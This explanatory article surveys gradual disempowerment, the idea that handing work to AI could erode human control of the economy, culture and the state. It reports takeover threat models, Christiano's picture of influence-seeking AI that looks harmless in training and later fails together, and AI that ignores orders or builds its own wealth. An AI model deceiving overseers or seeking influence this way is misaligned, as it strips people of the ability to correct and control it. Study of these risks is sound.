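# Losing Control to AI Gradually: Catastrophe Without a Decisive Moment

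## What does it mean to lose control gradually?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a coordinated seizure of power by artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers who worry about it think that companies, governments and individuals could hand so much work and so many decisions to AI systems that people would permanently lose the ability to steer their own societies. Each handover could look reasonable to whoever made it.

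Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave gradual loss of control its present name in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, people could lose control if AI simply became a more competitive choice than a person in nearly every role, from office work to companionship, until firms and governments could run without people. This could happen even if AI never rebelled or improved in jumps. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead describe a takeover, in which AI systems seize control relatively suddenly and against human will. They succeed because their abilities have jumped, or because many of them have acted together against the people who run them.

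### The main terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave a similar definition, sorting dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A person can recover from having a car stolen, but a lifetime prison sentence counts as terminal, just as death does. Gradual disempowerment is closer to the prison sentence than to death, because in many versions of it people stay alive and even comfortable. The loss must be permanent, so Bostrom did not count even a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, since humanity could eventually recover from it.

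Human influence means people's ability to command resources and affect the outcomes of large social systems. People use it when they boycott a company or go on strike. Delegation means giving an AI system work or decisions that people used to do, whether or not a person still signs off. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, from CBS News, illustrates the pressure to delegate with an imaginary hammer factory. The owner knows the workers' families and does not want to fire anyone. But a competitor has bought robots that make hammers and AI agents that run the office, and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner replaces everybody. This is delegation even if the owner still approves the accounts each month.

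Alignment has two senses. An AI system is aligned when it does what its developers or users want. For example, an aligned scheduling assistant books the meeting its user asked for without cancelling three others to make room. A social system, such as a market or a government, is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which people in rich countries can reliably buy even though the farmers, shippers and baristas behind it are mostly pursuing their own interests. This works because customers have money, which they get mainly by being paid for their work. If AI did that work instead, the economy might stop supplying what people want, even if every AI system in it did exactly what its owner asked.

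Disempowerment is relative when people live well but have less and less influence. A household might live comfortably on a government payment funded by AI profits, even though no employer needs its labour and its spending is a shrinking share of the market. It is absolute when people can no longer secure even basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid that household for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss too, even if nobody's quality of life falls.

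Some people who work on AI safety expect most of the risk to fall within "crunch time", the period around the arrival of human-level AI. Gradual disempowerment fits poorly with that expectation, because much of the loss of control could come from the ordinary use of AI over a longer period.

### How the idea developed

Bostrom divided existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bangs are relatively sudden. In a crunch, human life goes on but humanity never reaches its potential. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation carries on but develops in a direction that gradually and irrevocably removes the things people value. His main example of a whimper is evolutionary competition, such as a race to colonise space in which selection would favour whoever spent all their resources on launching more probes. He gave AI no special role in whimpers, and listed badly programmed superintelligence,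 meaning AI far more capable than people, under bangs and shrieks. He contributed the idea that a slow disaster can still be urgent, because near-term choices may put humanity on the track towards it and this sort of competition could prove impossible to stop once it had begun.

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) connected slow failure to the way engineers build AI. He thought the familiar picture of a malicious system surprising its creators was probably wrong, and he offered a two-part account of failure instead.

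The slow loss of control begins with measurement. Machine learning, the method behind modern AI, works by trial and error, so it is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly and poor at pursuing others. Persuading a voter is easier than helping him work out what he should think, and reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Institutions therefore set their AI systems to pursue stand-ins for what they care about. A police force might aim for fewer complaints. At first that would mean better policing, but eventually the easiest way to get fewer complaints would be to hide failures and suppress the people complaining. Christiano expected people to notice such problems at first and fix the measures. As the systems grew more complex, people would no longer be able to work out the fixes themselves and would have to automate that work too, again with measurable targets.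 Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong, because for some time people really would be getting richer.

The sudden part concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training could produce them by accident, because a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well in training. They would make themselves useful and look harmless while society came to depend on them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might make some of them fail, the failures would spread to others, and people would be unable to recover. Christiano described this as a rapid change that begins in the world of the slow part, so the gradual decline may help bring about the collapse. He also acknowledged that if AI progressed fast enough, he would expect something closer to the familiar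 picture.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why delegating work to AI could be hard to undo. Suppose people have handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. That workforce would be far more powerful than humanity and could stop any attempt to reverse the change. Counting the AI workers, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing it.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, shifted attention from what AI systems want to how companies compete. His main story, the production web, runs as follows:

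- Technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind.
- Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade with one another faster than human-run companies can. Eventually they need nothing from outside their own network.
- Software and robots replace nearly all the workers in the network within a few years, and the workers get very generous retirement packages. Goods become cheap and plentiful.
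- Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Lawyers cannot show that anyone has suffered harm, because competition law looks at consumer welfare and consumers are doing well. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them quiet.
- People eventually agree that the companies are working against human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people's basic needs depend on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down until humans die out.

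Critch then retold the story with the details changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or decline. Every version ends the same way. He compared the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, where if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. On this view, correcting or shutting down one AI system or one company would not be enough to change the outcome.

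The story's first readers asked why a company whose AI managers faithfully served its shareholders would carry on while those shareholders ran out of food and air. Critch answered that a board might tell its automated chief executive to stop checking in, because the meetings made the company slower than its rivals. The system would be obeying the board, but after each such order the company would serve its owners a little less well. His critics thought that looking after people would always take a tiny share of a rich economy's resources, so companies could afford it. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought that companies that ignored human values would have a larger advantage early in the race. The story by itself cannot settle this disagreement, because it assumes that competition is fierce enough to push companies into neglecting people.

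Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell restated the production web in 2023 as part of a general classification of large-scale risks from AI. In the passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, institutions face pressure to automate so they can work faster, and to deal with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. Critch and Russell also say more plainly than the original story did that regulators would have to act with foresight.

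In the philosophy paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) used the term "accumulative risk" for harms that build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She argued that disinformation, surveillance and job losses could lead to existential catastrophe in this way, though many researchers had treated them as a separate subject.

In January 2025 Kulveit, Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud brought the economy, culture and the state into a single argument. They proposed that these systems have served people tolerably well largely because they have depended on people to run them, and that AI could end this dependence in all three at once. A version appeared later that year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

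### Slow, unintended and unmarked

Control can be lost slowly, without anyone intending it, and without any event marking the loss. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario with all three features, but a scenario can have one without the others. Discussions of gradual disempowerment often treat the three as one claim.

A slow loss of control can be deliberate. In Bostrom's second example of a whimper, a hostile alien civilisation conquers a humanity that has spread across many galaxies. The conquest is slow only because the distances are so large. A government could also deliberately remove its citizens' rights over decades.

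An unintended loss of control can be quick. Critch wrote separate stories for worlds where AI develops slowly and where it develops fast, and he thought processes like the competition in the production web could arise in both. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that "gradual" here means gradual compared with a takeover, and that the whole process might take only a few years.

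A slow, unintended loss of control can also end in an obvious event. In Kasirzadeh's version, society weakens until something triggers the collapse. Conversely, a loss of control that AI systems do seek might happen without any visible sign. Christiano imagined military leaders who give an order one day and find that it is ignored, because they had already lost control at some earlier time they could not identify.

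People in these stories often act deliberately, but they do not intend the combined result. AI companies that lobby against regulation, for example, mean to protect their profits. The AI systems do not have to intend the result either. Mowshowitz notes that they need not be misaligned, disobey instructions, revolt or collude. He wrote this partly in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who in Mowshowitz's account had assumed that the danger must come from AI systems coordinating with one another. Evidence that AI systems do not conspire would be a good reason to worry less about a takeover, but a much weaker reason to worry less about a loss of control that comes from competition between their owners.

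"No event marks it" is also ambiguous. It could mean that no single moment settles the outcome, or that such a moment exists but people don't notice it. Christiano's claim was about recognition, that there might be no definite point at which most people agreed things had gone wrong. In the production web, people do agree, but only after the chance to act has passed. Bostrom's remark about near-term choices allows for a third case, in which an early decision determines the outcome long before anyone feels the effects.

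### How widely people discuss it

In late 2026, gradual disempowerment is familiar to AI safety researchers but fairly new to others. Writers on the online forums where Christiano and Critch published were still linking to Christiano's post in March 2026. CBS News has since explained the idea to a general audience, under a headline that presented it as something readers had never heard of. Jay Chooi, who founded a company that measures what AI-driven robots can do, told CBS that gradual disempowerment is his top concern. He said that plenty of people talk about rogue AI hacking into data centres, but that the possibility of AI taking over simply by doing its job has not reached the mainstream. This is his impression, and CBS cites no survey to support it. In the same article, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, raises the narrower worry that people who stop practising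 a skill lose it, and that there may then be nobody left who can fix the system when it breaks.

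## How would delegating work to AI reduce human influence?

People influence large social systems in two ways. They have explicit control when they act to change what a system does, for example by voting or by boycotting a company. They have implicit control because the system needs their work and cooperation. A hospital that treated its nurses badly enough would lose them, even if none of them complained or joined a union. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. If AI did most of the work, people could still vote and shop, but companies and governments would no longer need them.

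### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument as six claims. Some have much better support than others.

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will. History supports this, since governments have seized property and revoked rights within a few years.
2. Explicit and implicit control together keep these systems in line with what people want. This is an interpretation of history. Nobody can test it directly, because no society has ever run without people.
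3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of control weaken. This is a forecast, which leans on economic models and on a comparison with states that live off oil.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that harm people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Websites already compete to keep people scrolling, for example. How much further AI would push this is a guess.
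5. When people lose influence over one system, they become more likely to lose it over the others. There are many examples of companies using money to gain political power, but none of the whole process running to its end.
6. If people lose influence over all the systems together, they could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually unable to feed themselves. This has no precedent and follows only if the other claims are right.

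Much of the disagreement is about whether people really would lose control once nobody needed their work.

### The economy

About 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) goes to paying people for their work, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Because people do most of the producing and buying, a company usually can't make money without hiring people and selling them something they want.

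If AI did the work, people would earn less, and companies would have more reason to build data centres and power stations for other companies' AI. Consumer spending would not have to fall as a share of GDP when wages did, because households also spend pensions, benefits and dividends. A country could keep consumer spending near 70% of GDP for years by paying people benefits, but their spending would then depend on whoever set the payments.

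Earlier machines replaced workers only in narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still decides what to calculate. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2018 that AI might compete with people across nearly all mental work, which would leave displaced workers with no harder job to move into.

AI workers would also weaken explicit control. A strike works because the employer cannot easily replace the strikers. Some people also refuse to work in industries they consider harmful, which makes it harder for those industries to recruit. Neither would put much pressure on an employer who could use AI instead.

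Competition pushes companies to delegate work to AI, as in Critch's production web. They might do so quickly, because training an accountant takes years, while a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computers that run it. Employers also have to pay social security contributions for a person and follow minimum-wage and safety rules, while an AI system brings few equivalent costs.

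Expecting a job to be automated could also make that happen sooner. A student who thinks AI will soon translate contracts well has little reason to spend five years learning to do it, and law firms have little reason to train her. That leaves fewer good translators, so more firms turn to AI. David Duvenaud, who helped develop the six-step argument, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that investors would eventually stop funding things like universities, because fully automated alternatives would give them a better return.

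Duvenaud thinks the trouble of involving people in work could outweigh what they add, though he accepts that comparative advantage suggests they will always have some job. Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to doubt that people would run out of work. Even if machines were better at everything, it would pay to use them where their lead was greatest and leave the rest to people. But if one careless person can hold up a warehouse full of robots, the owner may prefer to keep people out, even people who would work for almost nothing.

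### Why wages might rise before they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages would change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain point in this ranking, and that point rises each year. Producing anything takes a mixture of tasks, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can produce.

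In this model, automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also crowds people into fewer of those tasks, which lowers their pay. The first effect is larger early on, and the crowding is larger later. People lose their advantage over machines completely once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

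K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, and L is the amount of labour. Beyond that point employers can swap people for machines freely, so a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital.

In one illustration, there are ten units of capital for every unit of labour, so people lose their advantage when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and start to drop at about 83%. When machines can do 91% of tasks, wages have fallen by about 85%, to the level they would have had with no automation, while total output has risen throughout.

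That illustration holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality automation makes capital more profitable, so investors build more of it, K rises, and people keep their advantage for longer. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. They simulated four versions of it:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
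| Business as usual | They take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks always remain | Wages keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | They can do every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | They can do every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | They quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |

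After the collapse in the baseline AGI scenario, the economy settles into growth of 18% a year while wages stay flat, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, the flat wage is a little over a third of the starting wage.

If the AGI scenarios are right, rising wages today are weak evidence that workers are safe, because wages would rise at first even if they later fell. But these scenarios are simulations, and in two of the four, wages keep rising or recover. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a chart of wages that follows the scenario in which machines end up doing everything. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which scenario comes about depends on how hard the remaining tasks are and how fast AI improves.

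Wages also depend on other assumptions. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages can peak after about 10 years and collapse within 25, even if some tasks always remain for people. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even after machines can do every task.

A fall in wages also need not mean a loss of influence. In the model, a single household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it gets richer even as its wages collapse. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites several other models that predict a steep fall in labour's share of income, and points out that everyone has a brain to work with, whereas a small group owns much of the capital and an even smaller one owns AI services. Moving income from labour to capital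 would therefore increase inequality unless governments stepped in. People who owned capital might still keep some influence through it.

### Culture

Culture here means beliefs, customs, values, art and media. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as spreading from person to person and competing, much as organisms compete to reproduce. Some, such as recipes and money, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread by force or by exploiting people's weaknesses.

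Every culture so far has needed living people to carry it. A sect that told its members to stop eating would not last long, and communities with very destructive customs tended to lose out to their neighbours. This limited how harmful a culture could become, but only loosely, since ideologies have still driven people to genocide.

Ideologies have needed people to spread them, which has limited those that harm their believers. AI could remove this limit by taking over the work that people do in making and spreading culture. Printing presses and video cameras changed how ideas travelled, but people still wrote the books and decided which ones to pass on. AI systems can write a story, recommend it to readers and summarise it for them, and developers can then train the next system on it. If AI did most of this work, an ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined or killed its believers.

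The main example so far of behaviour spreading between AI systems is Sydney, a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Users could then get models from other companies to behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting. This suggests that AI systems can pick up behaviour from each other through published text, though Kulveit and colleagues note that the case did little harm. People did much of the spreading because Sydney interested them, so it is not yet an example of culture that can continue without people.

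People have ordinary reasons to use AI in their cultural lives. An AI companion is more patient than most friends, and a personalised song costs very little to make. As more conversation and entertainment involves AI, people who avoid it will miss more of what others are talking about. People might eventually need AI to participate in some parts of culture, just as most people need a lawyer to deal with a court.

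AI could also speed up cultural change even while people are still the audience. Websites already test different versions of their content to see which holds attention longest. AI could run far more of these tests, including on conspiracy theories and political messages. People took years to learn to recognise spam, and they would have less time to learn to recognise the tricks that this testing finds.

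Kulveit and colleagues suggest that humans could end up with little say over how culture develops, even while producing more and better cultural work than ever. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous artists in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

This part of the argument relies heavily on the analogy with evolution. It includes no estimate of how much protection from harmful ideas has come from communities dying out and how much from schools, critics and laws. It is also hard to say what it would mean for culture to drift away from what people want, because culture shapes what they want. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that one can still ask whether a cultural change makes people better or worse off.

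### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped push states to develop institutions that included more of their people and responded to them. A state that needed a motivated army and a skilled workforce had good reason to offer schooling and political rights. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated their people well for the past two or three centuries because "they've needed us".

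AI could reduce this dependence in several areas:

- Taxes: if AI did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from AI profits. Governments would have less to gain from educating people and helping them to earn more.
- Force: a government cannot afford to antagonise its soldiers and police, or the communities they come from. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated weapons might not. AI surveillance could also let police stop a protest before it began.
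- Law and administration: officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply a rule, and people can question them about it. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might become too complicated for anyone to use without AI's help.

Elections could continue even as people lose influence. Duvenaud expects politicians to rely increasingly on AI advisers, and thinks voters may feel better represented as a result, at least in the short run. He expects whichever party is in office to face the same pressure to compete, and does not expect any one party to seize power and keep it. Voters could therefore keep electing politicians who promise to keep people in charge but fail to do so.

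Duvenaud also thinks that mass unemployment could make governments more repressive. Governments can tolerate protesters who block roads partly because most people have jobs to go to. If 30% or 40% of the population were free to protest all day, he argues, the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. It would also have less reason to let people move freely, because it would no longer need them to get to work. Wiblin pointed out the tension in saying that people would lose political power because they had become too good at protesting, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. This is a conjecture, and he offered no case in which it has happened.

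### What has happened in oil states

Some governments already depend less on taxing their people because they get much of their income from outside payments, usually for oil. Political scientists call these countries "rentier states". In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) traces the idea to scholars of the Middle East in the 1970s and 1980s, who argued that governments with such income had no need to raise taxes and so became less accountable to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state funded by AI profits might become less accountable in the same way.

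The overall pattern across countries fits this argument. Ross compared countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960, or at independence if that came later. Those that became democratic early and stayed that way, such as Portugal and Spain, had little or no oil. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of 29 studies and also found that more oil went with less democracy, though the strength of the link varied by region and with countries' institutions.

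It is less clear that oil is the cause. A country might depend on oil because bad government has kept its other industries from growing. Haber and Menaldo (*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, 2008) tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past. They found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. In a reply, Andersen and Ross note that the later version of this work covers 1800 to 2006. Ross thinks oil's effect appeared only after the 1970s, and if he is right, an average over two centuries could hide it.

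When Bergougui and Murshed (2020) did not account for the democratic institutions that countries already had, they found signs that oil harmed democracy in 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014. This suggests that those earlier institutions also explain at least part of the pattern.

The closest evidence to the AI argument comes from Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*. They assembled better data on government revenue and found that oil wealth does make countries less democratic. The effect came mainly from changes in how governments got their money, and it built up over a long period. If the source of the money is what matters, income from AI could have a similar effect.

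Researchers disagree about how this works. A popular explanation is that people pay less attention to how the government spends money that they did not pay in tax. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues tested this in *Taxation without representation*, using experiments in Ghana and Uganda where people could sign petitions and donate money towards scrutinising government spending. About half did so, whether the money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. A later article on these experiments, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, suggests that people may feel they own all public money, and may not notice taxes that are built into prices. This is good evidence that people would still demand answers from a government funded by AI, but it does not settle whether the government would have to give any, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

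Oil states are an imperfect guide to AI in other ways too. Ross concludes that oil's most reliable effect is to stop autocracies from becoming democratic, which is weaker evidence about what would happen to an established democracy. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would also have to keep those companies happy, whereas oil money often goes straight to the state. But oil states still need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials. AI could reduce that need too, so its effect might be larger than oil's.

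### A worked example

Suppose a state raises 100 units of revenue a year, 50 of them from taxes on people's work. The revenue from those taxes halves in each of the next two decades, and taxes on AI profits fill the gap.

| Source of revenue | Now | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's work | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| AI profits | 0 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Everything else | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

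Total revenue shows no sign of trouble, because the government can still pay for the same schools and hospitals. The breakdown is more informative, but only if the treasury lists tax on AI profits separately. If it includes that tax in ordinary company tax, readers will see only that companies are paying more. The decline in revenue from people's work also seems to slow, because that revenue falls by 25 in the first decade and 12.5 in the second, although it halves both times.

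The budget does not show whose cooperation the government needs. Suppose a long strike wipes out a tenth of the revenue from people's work. The government loses 5 units if the strike happens now, 2.5 if it happens in ten years and 1.25 if it happens in twenty. If AI companies instead move a tenth of their taxable profits abroad, the government loses nothing now, 2.5 units in ten years and 3.75 in twenty. The companies can therefore do as much damage to the budget as the strikers in ten years, and three times as much in twenty.

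The financial case for educating people also weakens as their work brings in less tax. Suppose a training programme costs 2 units a year and raises the tax revenue from people's work by a tenth. It brings in 5 units a year now and 2.5 in ten years, which covers its cost, but in twenty years it brings in only 1.25 and loses money. A finance ministry could then cut it without wishing anyone harm.

The "everything else" row can also be misleading, because some of it is probably sales tax. The budget doesn't show whether people paid that tax out of their wages, in which case the state is drawing on their work, or out of a state benefit, in which case it is taking back its own money.

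These invented numbers illustrate a change in bargaining power. The government's behaviour might not change, because voters could still insist on the training programme and remove a government that cut it.

### Why the systems may fail to correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state influence one another whether or not that influence serves people. This challenges the usual expectation that these systems will keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking, and governments have used their control of information to justify seizing their citizens' property.

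Delegating work to AI could create a feedback loop. A company that replaces staff with AI could spend some of the savings on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes AI seem more acceptable. The looser rules would then let it replace more staff. The companies that own most of the largest social media sites are already investing heavily in advanced AI, so they have a commercial interest in what the public thinks of it.

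The tobacco case can also support a more hopeful view, because many governments did eventually restrict smoking, even though it took decades. The worry about AI is that the people who would have to push for a correction would be losing their economic leverage at the same time.

Solving an economic problem can also make people more dependent on government. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which AI raises total output and the wages of people whose work complements it, but lowers the wages of people it can replace. Taxing the first group and paying the second could leave everyone better off. But as AI spreads, the government has to take a growing share of the first group's wages to keep the gap between the groups the same. Redistribution therefore depends on a government willing to keep raising this tax.

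People who lived on such payments would also depend on the state, which would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would respond to losing economic influence by relying more on their political influence, which AI might also be weakening. Duvenaud adds that if the total to share were fixed, each group would gain by arguing that others deserved less, and the government would have to decide whose way of life to pay for. He concedes that people might avoid this by jointly demanding a larger total.

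The same problem arises with culture. A government could protect people from manipulative AI media by regulating it, but it would then have more power over what its citizens read and watch. Giving citizens more direct power over the government would help limit that power, but it would also leave the government more exposed to any influence AI had on public opinion.

There may also be no unaffected system left to repair the others, because people have separate reasons to bring AI into each one. AI companies lobby against regulation, countries race one another to develop AI, and some people with AI partners want to reduce the stigma around such relationships.

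*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, takes a more optimistic view. It argues that governments can direct some of the gains from automation to people who lose their jobs, and that politics will protect people from other kinds of disempowerment, because they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people may keep the vote, but doubt that it would give them as much influence. People could lose their place in the economy and still control AI through their governments if the law alone is enough to make votes count. But if votes count partly because governments have needed voters to work, pay taxes and fight, voters would lose influence as AI took over those roles, even if nobody changed the constitution.

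## Would the people who own and govern AI lose control as well?

If companies and governments no longer needed most people's work, those who still owned the companies and held office might keep control of AI while everyone else lost influence. That would be terrible for most people, but Kulveit and colleagues warn of a broader loss of control, in which even owners and officials lose it.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this broader loss is likely. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing scenarios either require misaligned AI or end in rule by a few people. He thinks everyone could lose control even if developers had solved alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He had spent a couple of days on the question and called his notes very rough. Jan Kulveit, David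 Duvenaud and others replied in the comments.

### Owners would still have an income

Davidson accepts that wages may disappear, but argues that the income workers used to earn would then go to the people who own capital, a small fraction of the population. They could have AI systems invest their money, much as people now hand money to venture capital funds. Because an owner could compete without ever checking on the AI, Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead AI systems to own capital themselves.

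He also considers what would happen if AI systems did earn wages. Companies could copy them quickly, and the copies would compete for work until each earned barely enough to rent the computers it ran on, with nothing left to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

A critic in the same discussion replied that, by this reasoning, companies could never grow, because competition pushes their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson agreed that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, though he expected them to come close. The critic also warned that AI-run businesses could make investment hard to distinguish from consumption. For example, a tax inspector might not be able to tell whether a company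 was buying more computers to make money for its shareholders or because its AI systems favoured having more of them. Davidson thought this was a distinctive way for an economy to drift towards serving AI.

Kulveit objected that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on the state. Duvenaud answered that people who lose their savings can still earn a living if they have a job, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good reason to think people living on dividends would be more vulnerable to a bad government, but it does not show that governments would become more likely to take their property.

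Davidson suggested that the state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the state deciding each year to pay them. They would still need courts to protect their investments.

Duvenaud also doubted that ordinary people could invest in the most important companies. When he wrote, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their financial advice. Another participant pointed out that the rules excluding these people would exclude most AI systems too. Davidson concluded that such rules would favour the people who were allowed to invest. That outcome fits his prediction of rule by a few better than it fits a loss of control by everyone.

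### Did owning land protect the aristocracy?

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that even the owners would lose control. He compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed huge investments, so they seemed well placed to stay in charge. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best. Millidge gives five reasons:

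- The most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories, railways and other things that aristocrats did not already own.
- Aristocrats could not simply buy a share of everything. Most of the growth came from new businesses, and many founders started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they needed little money from outside.
- Landlords knew what a field would yield and could set a farmer's rent to match. They knew much less about what a factory would earn on the same land, so the manufacturer kept more of the gain.
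- Rapid growth created so much new wealth that old fortunes became a small part of the total.
- Owners have limited control over managers, who know far more about the business and pay more attention to it.

He illustrates the fall in the owners' share with a small leak. If people lose 1% of their share of the economy to AI systems in each round of investment, their share after n rounds is

0.99ⁿ

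of what it was at the start. It falls by half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that established owners today probably capture less than half of new value, so he expects the real decline to be much faster.

This calculation assumes that wealth leaks in only one direction. Suppose people lose a fraction a of their share in each round, but AI systems lose a fraction b of theirs to people, perhaps through taxes. People's share then settles at

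b / (a + b)

If a is 1% and b is 3%, people end up with 75% of the economy, however many rounds pass. Owners could therefore keep most of the economy without capturing every gain, if enough of the wealth came back to them.

The history is also less clear than Millidge suggests. A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families who kept their titles and money. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the 18th century, out of 170 to 190 million people, and today's titled British families are a tiny remnant of that class. Neither reader gave figures for what happened to the other families' fortunes. Some aristocrats became industrialists, so ownership may have protected the families who moved their money in time. Others lost their land to revolutions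 and land reform, and we can infer little from that about whether they would have lost it through peaceful competition.

Millidge's main claim is about power, so the example of rich heirs does not refute it. He expects people to live better during the transition even as their share of the economy shrinks, and compares them to aristocrats' descendants, who have modern medicine but no longer run the country. He thinks people's political power would probably last longer than their economic power.

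AI could also differ from the industrialists, who worked for themselves, because an aligned AI system would work for its owner. As another reader put it, if the industrialists had been like this, aristocrats who held a given share of the capital would also have had the same share of all industrialists and workers, fully dedicated to making them richer. Aligned AI systems that managed capital might know far more than its owners but would have no interests of their own to pursue at the owners' expense.

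Millidge assumes that some AI agents would be independent and able to build up their own wealth. He says companies have little direct economic reason to build such agents, and expects them to arise through mistakes, hostile people or companies gradually allowing agents more autonomy. A reader disagreed about the incentive, arguing that an agent able to pursue long-term goals would be worth more to an employer, as a person with that ability is. If Millidge is right about how owners would lose control, they would lose it because AI had stopped working for them, which fits Davidson's view that these stories depend heavily on misalignment.

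If AI did work for its owners, ownership might protect them better than it ever has. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that AI able to replace human labour would entrench existing powers. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes one way this could happen. If everyone had roughly equally good AI investment advisers, every fortune would grow at the same rate and nobody could catch up by working or starting a business, so today's inequality would last indefinitely.

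### Would wealthy people still shape culture?

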